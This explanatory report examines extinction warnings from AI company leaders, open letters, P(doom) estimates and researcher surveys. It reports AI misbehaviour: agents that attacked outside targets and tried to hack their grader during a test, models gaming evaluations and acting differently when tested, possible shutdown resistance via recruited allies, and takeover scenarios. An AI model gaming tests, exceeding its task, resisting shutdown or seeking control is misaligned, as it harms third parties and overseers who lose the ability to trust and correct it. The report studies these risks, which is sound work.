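# Extinction warnings from AI company leaders, and whether risk mitigation can keep pace with AI

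## The terms, the companies and the two questions

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images, sound or computer code and uses them to produce new material. Some of the people who build it, including the heads of the largest companies, have said that it could end human life or human control of the future. In 2023 several of those heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings raise two questions: how well does the evidence support them, and does the work of reducing the danger have to move as fast as the technology itself?

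Engineers train these systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They feed a network of simple processing units enormous numbers of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. This matters more now that many of the systems act as well as write. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. It uses tools, creates files, takes actions on the web and hands parts of the job to other agents.

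Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. As of December 2026, the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has Dario Amodei as chief executive; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; and Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, founded another, xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower AI development. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of these companies, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

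### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disaster

"Doom" and "catastrophe" are used for very different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "extinction" for the death of every living human. The usual illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). In it, a machine far more intelligent than people has the single goal of making paper clips. It takes resources from everything else and fights the humans who try to stop it, because they stand in the way of that goal.

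Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses any real influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People might stay alive and even prosper. This could happen without any single disaster, if governments and firms handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take the decisions back. Delegation that people could still reverse would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki add a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild. The term "existential risk" covers all of these outcomes.

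A catastrophe can be vast and still be recoverable. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set the threshold for such a catastrophe at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and give the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical case. Amodei (2026) gives a smaller example for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By itself, that would be terrible but recoverable.

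The distinction determines how much evidence a warning needs. People live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could wreck the internet does not explain this. A critic who shows that killing everyone is very hard still has not addressed disempowerment, which requires no deaths.

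### Loss of control and misuse

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with ties to states already use general-purpose systems in their cyber operations. The software may work exactly as its makers designed it. In a loss of control, the AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct it. In the example that most alarmed the industry in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei put the economic damage at close to nothing.

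Whether that incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and the Hugging Face attack arguably qualifies. It clearly does not meet the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. A graded scale, which Uuk and colleagues take from earlier work by Charlotte Stix and others, is more useful. It runs from "deviation", which causes little harm and is easy to interrupt, through bounded loss of control, which is severe but can still be stopped, to strict loss of control, which is severe and hard to stop. The incident was a deviation, whereas the company leaders' warnings concern strict loss of control.

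The two dangers call for different defences. Limits on who may use a model, and on what it will help with, address misuse but do little about a model that breaks rules while its operators have ordinary aims. The dangers also overlap. A person could deliberately free an AI system from oversight, and an ability such as copying itself to new computers would help a criminal as well as a runaway system.

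### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. It can fail because the developers reward the wrong thing. Brookings describes a program trained to collect points in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Alignment can also fail when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

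Alignment and control are different properties. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims stays under their control, but that sufficient safety measures might also contain a system that does not pursue those aims. Alignment is also relative to a particular person's or group's aims, so a model that faithfully helps a terrorist is, for the moment, aligned with the terrorist.

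Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. People use the term for two different stages of this process. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and stated that the company was not there yet. In September, Amodei used it for AI's growing role in making the next generation of AI, a process already starting across the industry. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Claims that it has begun and claims that it has not happened can therefore both be true. Both stages affect control, because people would have to understand and check systems that they had a shrinking part in building, and speed, because each generation might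 arrive sooner than the last.

### What a P(doom) figure measures

P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, but the number is usually a personal judgment. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, which collects such figures, warns that they are not strictly comparable, because the speakers define doom differently and assume different time periods and conditions.

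Risk estimates can vary widely depending on which outcome they cover. Someone who thinks disempowerment is likely and extinction very unlikely may give a high or low number, depending on which one they think the question is about. The time period can matter as much. A steady risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over a decade and slightly more than half by the end of 2100. Some people also estimate the risk assuming that AI surpasses humans at nearly everything, while others account for the possibility that it never will.

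The trickiest difference is in how each speaker assumes people will respond to the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30 percent if companies race ahead and 4 percent if they hold back until their safeguards are ready, and thinks the two courses equally likely. Their overall figure is 17 percent, but they could correctly give any of the three numbers as their P(doom) in an interview. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what people do about it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds. A low figure may therefore reflect a prediction that people will take the warnings seriously, which makes it a poor argument for ignoring them.

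### How well the evidence supports the warnings

Each kind of evidence can settle a different question. Testimony from a company head shows what a person with access to unreleased models believes, or at least is willing to say in public, but not whether the belief is true. A survey can show whether a famous warning is typical of a field, but however many people respond, their answers are still guesses about an event without precedent. Theoretical argument establishes what follows from its premises and can cover systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested, but its conclusions depend on whether the premises will hold. Experiments show what a particular model did under conditions that researchers chose. Uuk and colleagues ask whether a test captures the property in its title (a model may seem to deceive when it is only repeating a pattern from its training data), whether it covers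 the whole of that property, and whether the result carries over to ordinary use. They use "plausible" to grade the evidence for a danger, not to estimate its probability. Incident reports describe events that happened outside the artificial conditions of a laboratory, but they include only what somebody noticed and disclosed. They seldom come with a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong, and the worst incidents might leave nobody able to report them. Measured trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish, record how fast something has changed so far. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the trend will continue and whether the thing it tracks is dangerous.

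Nothing on that list could confirm an extinction warning outright before the event, and no one would be left afterwards to learn from it. Governments face a milder form of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

### What it would mean for mitigation to keep pace

Risk mitigation is all work that lowers the chance of harm or limits the damage. It includes alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, company safeguards, law and society's own defences. Law has long lagged behind new technology (the "pacing problem"). Altman had society's defences in mind when he said that AI development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

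Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to compare the pace of AI progress and risk mitigation. A(t) is what AI systems can do at time t, and K(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap is G(t) = A(t) − K(t), and it widens whenever A grows faster than K. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. But the formula separates three demands that are often lumped together as "matching pace".

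One option is faster mitigation, which raises the growth of K without slowing the developers. Another is slower development, which lowers the growth of A. Amodei argues for the second through "pacing", a deliberate limit on the speed of progress so that risk prevention has time to catch up. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. A pause would halt training, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Daniel Eth, in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to choosing not to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car.

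People use these terms inconsistently. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, yet Scientific American quotes his own company, in June, as wanting the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement asks for less than its reputation suggests. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reproduces its one-sentence request, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, but does not ask anyone to start slowing down.

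The remaining demand, permission, is that developers go on to more capable models only when the safeguards for those models are ready. Pachocki leans this way in a passage that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, where he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety bars. In the formula, permission depends on the size of the gap and not on how fast it is changing. This is an advantage because equal growth in A and K only keeps the gap constant, which preserves the danger if the gap is already too wide. If the margin is comfortable, mitigation can fall behind for a while without harm. A permission rule could therefore allow very fast progress when safeguards are ready, or force what amounts to a pause when they are not.

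Such a rule needs somebody to judge when the safeguards are ready. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. But Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most of these arrangements were still voluntary. For the role of judge, Amodei proposes an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to the company who can check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents.

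## What AI company leaders and staff have said about extinction

In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to appear but much less likely to kill everyone. He argued that such a machine could wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, without hating people or caring much about them either way. He gave no probability or date. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the development of such machines. Company heads have rarely since warned of extinction this plainly and also given their reasons.

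### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, about a week earlier. The signatories wrote that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including the people building them, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and governments to step in if the labs refused. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. No pause followed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current systems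 are far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a different text, a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories: Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; Ilya Sutskever, who worked on every version of GPT up to then; and executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders had not signed.

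The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how AI might kill anyone. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes a preamble in which the organisers said that people find it hard to talk about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. This explains the statement's length but gives no reason to believe it. The reasons that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave in the press release are mostly reasons to prepare early. He said that few people were thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries have managed to cooperate against nuclear war. Unlike the March letter, which would have obliged AI companies to stop work, the statement also committed its signatories to nothing in particular, which may be why the heads of competing companies could all sign it.

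In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right, but the heads of the frontier developers did not sign.

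### Amodei's position in January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023. But he also criticized "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He argued that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, that they had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them, and that a predictable backlash had followed.

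He wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood, and that AI might not advance as fast as he imagined. He worried about systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought these might be only one or two years away.

He wanted limited rules because, he argued, regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He thought much stronger action might well become necessary, but that it would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had in January. He called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democratic countries held back. In an earlier interview, he had also said that anyone who proposed even a slight delay would be up against trillions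 of dollars of capital.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories do not use the word "extinction", but they say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

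The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, reported 1,324 signatories a few days later. Amodei signed, as did several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found nobody prominent from Musk's company. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

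The signatories are a minority of staff at each company. Andrew Trask divided the signatures at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his results: 9.8 percent of Anthropic (546 of 5,567 people), 3.3 percent of OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219). These figures are rough. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, at Google Cloud for instance, so the true DeepMind share is probably lower. A missing signature also doesn't mean disagreement, since people may not sign a public list because they are busy, wary of their employer or unaware of it. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than everyone else.

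The signatories had very different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the moment when AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option to slow down later, supported by a third party, rather than a pause.

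Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, thought the letter far too soft. He found "not guaranteed" a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and experts who put it above 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but defends it because it let people with different views of the danger support the same preparation. That is probably why so many signed. The 1,324 signatures are therefore good evidence of support for the request, but they don't reliably indicate how many employees expect extinction.

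### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the July list, resigned six weeks later, on 8 September, and explained why in a series of posts on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from its main body of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his best-known claim, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that senior people who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private.

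Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible lab and so was racing to get there first. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon told CNN he was scared of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of today's models. He told the Wall Street Journal that the technology could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to the newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to call for different conditions.

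He had less to gain financially than most insiders. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his shares would have vested.

Several of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his claim about them within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His reason was that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models that may outperform their supervisors, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally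 more concerned.

Others agreed without giving a probability. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said that the fear was common among her peers and that no viable scientific plan existed for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares to raise humanity's chances by one percentage point. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but he found the pace terrifying and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways things could go badly.

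Only one serving researcher, Hubinger, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, and he was talking about the next decade. Press coverage tended to merge these posts into a claim that AI researchers in general gave that figure. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low. The people who replied to Coxon also chose to do so, and a colleague who thought the fear overblown had little reason to say so underneath a post that tens of millions of people were reading. The replies show that serious fear of extinction exists among senior safety staff at Anthropic, and to some extent at OpenAI and DeepMind, but they cannot show how common it is.

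### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York on Saturday 12 September, and Musk quoted it on X an hour later, writing "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed working through. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, although Berkowitz found his support surprising on the grounds that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

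The three men were endorsing slower development, and none of them put a probability on extinction that day. Altman meant a fairly mild slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and other safety work have real costs.

Amodei based his argument on two recent developments, and it does not rest on a stated chance of extinction either. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly doing the work of building AI. He also said that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI agents had shown a degree of misalignment that would have been catastrophic in a more capable swarm. These developments led him to worry about an internet takeover within six to twelve months and the economic damage it would do. Beyond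 that, he said only that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

This makes the essay less dramatic than Coxon's posts and easier to check, because the period Amodei named ends in September 2027. But he predicted only what agents might be able to do, so an undamaged internet would not prove him wrong.

Amodei also explained why he favours slowing down now but opposed it in 2023. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so he compared studying them to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he considers them an almost endless source of insight. He believes that if slowing down gave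 alignment researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use that time to reduce the danger greatly.

The explanation works well for laboratory research but less well for the other things the 2023 signatories wanted time for, such as shared safety rules and outside audits, because nobody needed more capable models to start on those. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

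Amodei has accepted a slowdown of limited length, but he still rejects a pause. In January he had said that stronger action required stronger evidence of concrete danger, and in September he pointed to two pieces of evidence that he had not had before. Anthropic had already moved partway toward this position in June, when it supported having the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause. Amodei still worries about authoritarian countries, the concern that made a slowdown "untenable" in January. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

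### The Toronto lectures in November

Paul Christiano gave the most detailed warning of the year. At OpenAI, he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and led AI safety work for the US government. In September, he wrote only that recent progress made him see a meaningful risk. In November, he gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

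Christiano began on 9 November with the claim he considered most important, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, even a US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it. His definition is close to permanent disempowerment and does not require mass death.

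One of Christiano's reasons, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is his worry that models are learning to game the grading, because training rewards them for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people. Tests may not reveal this. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator. He also said a system might resist being shut down by recruiting human allies and playing off people with conflicting aims. If a government then took drastic action, an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether an AI, a technology company or the government itself had caused the trouble.

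Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano made one main request of the companies, that they stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being built, and the American labs would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

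According to Field, Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

### The probabilities

Many of the numbers people quote come from interviews, where the speaker had a few seconds to define the outcome. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of them. The table below adds the occasion, the outcome and, if the speaker gave one, the time span.

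| Speaker and occasion | Outcome | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Australian Broadcasting Corporation, July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | About 20% |
| Amodei, Logan Bartlett's podcast, October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Musk, Abundance Summit, March 2024 | AI ends humanity | Not stated | 10–20% |
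| Hinton, CNN, August 2026 | P(doom) | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, Toronto, November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies build as fast as they can | Not stated | "Coin flip" |
| Christiano, Toronto, November 2026 | Misalignment ends normal life: death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
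| Christiano, reported 17 November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| Christiano, interview with Patel, November 2026 | A superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists, if nobody slows down | One year | 1 in 3 |

Amodei's range refers to something broader than extinction, though people often repeat it as his extinction estimate. Musk's figure is hardly independent evidence, because he gave it by saying that he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling, but he still thinks the guess is worth making. In September, Zeteo reports, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate for extinction. Bengio at least built his number from separate estimates, including a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human level within a decade.

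Christiano's four figures are consistent because they cover different outcomes. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports both the coin flip, which is for the most reckless path, and the 20 percent, which includes people harmed in a struggle over control that the AI might lose. The 10 percent, from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, covers only a successful takeover. The one in three is the chance that a sufficiently powerful system exists. If a takeover next year would require such a system, the 10 percent and the one in three together imply about a 30 percent chance that the system would take over. This estimate is rough, because the one in three is conditional on nobody slowing down and the 10 percent may not be. A critic could dispute whether such a system will exist so soon, or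 whether it would turn on people if it did.

### Leaders and technologists who disagree

Several prominent opponents of the September proposals disputed the remedy. Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces significant liability for harm, and that each can set its own pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces were enough and no new laws or regulations were necessary. Both men, as Huamani reports them, were in effect saying that companies can handle the danger separately. In these remarks, neither addressed what happens if one company's mistake harms everyone else.

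The disagreement at Microsoft was narrower. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, objected to Anthropic treating its Claude models as if they were persons, which he believes makes the risks worse. But he also called controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity an immense challenge.

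A senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries who don't share these concerns catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily instead of waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the campaign was a bid for favourable regulation.

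Yann LeCun rejects the extinction claim. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. In the post that Scribner quotes, LeCun agrees with Hinton that any P(doom) figure is a wild guess, but he considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Like the 2023 extinction statement, the post offers no argument for its comparison, but LeCun has argued his case elsewhere. In 2024 he wrote that controlling machines much smarter than people isn't an urgent worry until someone has at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He thinks current systems lack even a cat's understanding of the physical world.

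LeCun's house-cat remark was about the systems of 2024, and AI has since become much better at mathematics, programming and unsupervised work. LeCun can reply that none of this amounts to understanding the physical world. Hubinger also rates the risk from current models as low. The two disagree about future systems, both how soon anyone could build them and whether their makers would know how to control them by then.

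## What surveys of researchers, staff and forecasters found

Company leaders and the employees who sign open letters are a small, self-selected part of the field, so their warnings cannot show what the typical AI researcher thinks. To find out, several groups have surveyed thousands of people. Two of the results seem to conflict. In one survey, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent. In another, only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

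### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first of these surveys. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague about the topic.

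Each respondent saw one of three versions of the survey's extinction question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version named future AI advances as the cause and set no deadline. Another added a 100-year limit, and the third covered only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about how likely AI's long-run effects were to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

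| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI better than people at every task has extremely bad effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave the bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. All four questions also covered outcomes other than extinction, such as permanent disempowerment, so none of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone.

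On the general question, the median and the mean are far apart. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 percent, for example, the median, or midpoint of the ranked answers, would be 5 percent, and the mean would be 16.2 percent. Without the 74, the mean would fall below 10 percent and the median would stay at 5. So the median describes the researcher in the middle, while a very worried minority raises the mean. The mean is still a legitimate summary, since someone with no idea whom to believe might adopt the view of a respondent picked at random, which in this example would give them a probability of 16.2 percent on average.

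About 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from such AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

These numbers are three years old. They had barely changed since the 2022 survey, when the general question had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 15.7 percent, though only 149 people answered it. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, covers only 2022 and 2023. The results therefore predate both developments that Amodei gave as his reasons for wanting to slow down.

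### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting an outcome or requesting a probability. According to the team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 people in over 90 countries answered, and only about 3 percent named existential risk.

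Both surveys can be right, because a person can take a risk seriously without worrying about it most. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance that AI leads to extinction, but is nearly certain that it will fill elections with fake videos, may well name fake videos as the greatest worry. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought in much the same way. Asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

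The London result is good evidence that extinction does not preoccupy the field, but it does not show that the other 97 percent consider the risk negligible. The team nevertheless answered the question in its paper's title with "Our survey suggests not". It does not claim that its respondents can predict the future, and values their answers as a record of how people close to the technology see its risks. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views.

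The two results are still in some tension. A 5 percent chance of killing everyone alive works out at about 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the other risks people worry about could cause. A researcher who fully believed the figure would have a strong reason to put extinction first. Perhaps people don't rank their worries by expected deaths. It is also possible that many who answered 5 percent meant little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

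### Who answered, and how the wording affected them

In the AI Impacts survey, 85 percent of the people contacted did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. The organisers also have ties to the AI safety community, and some recipients may have recognised their names.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these objections in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over a question about extinction. Her best argument is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey out of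 fear of it.

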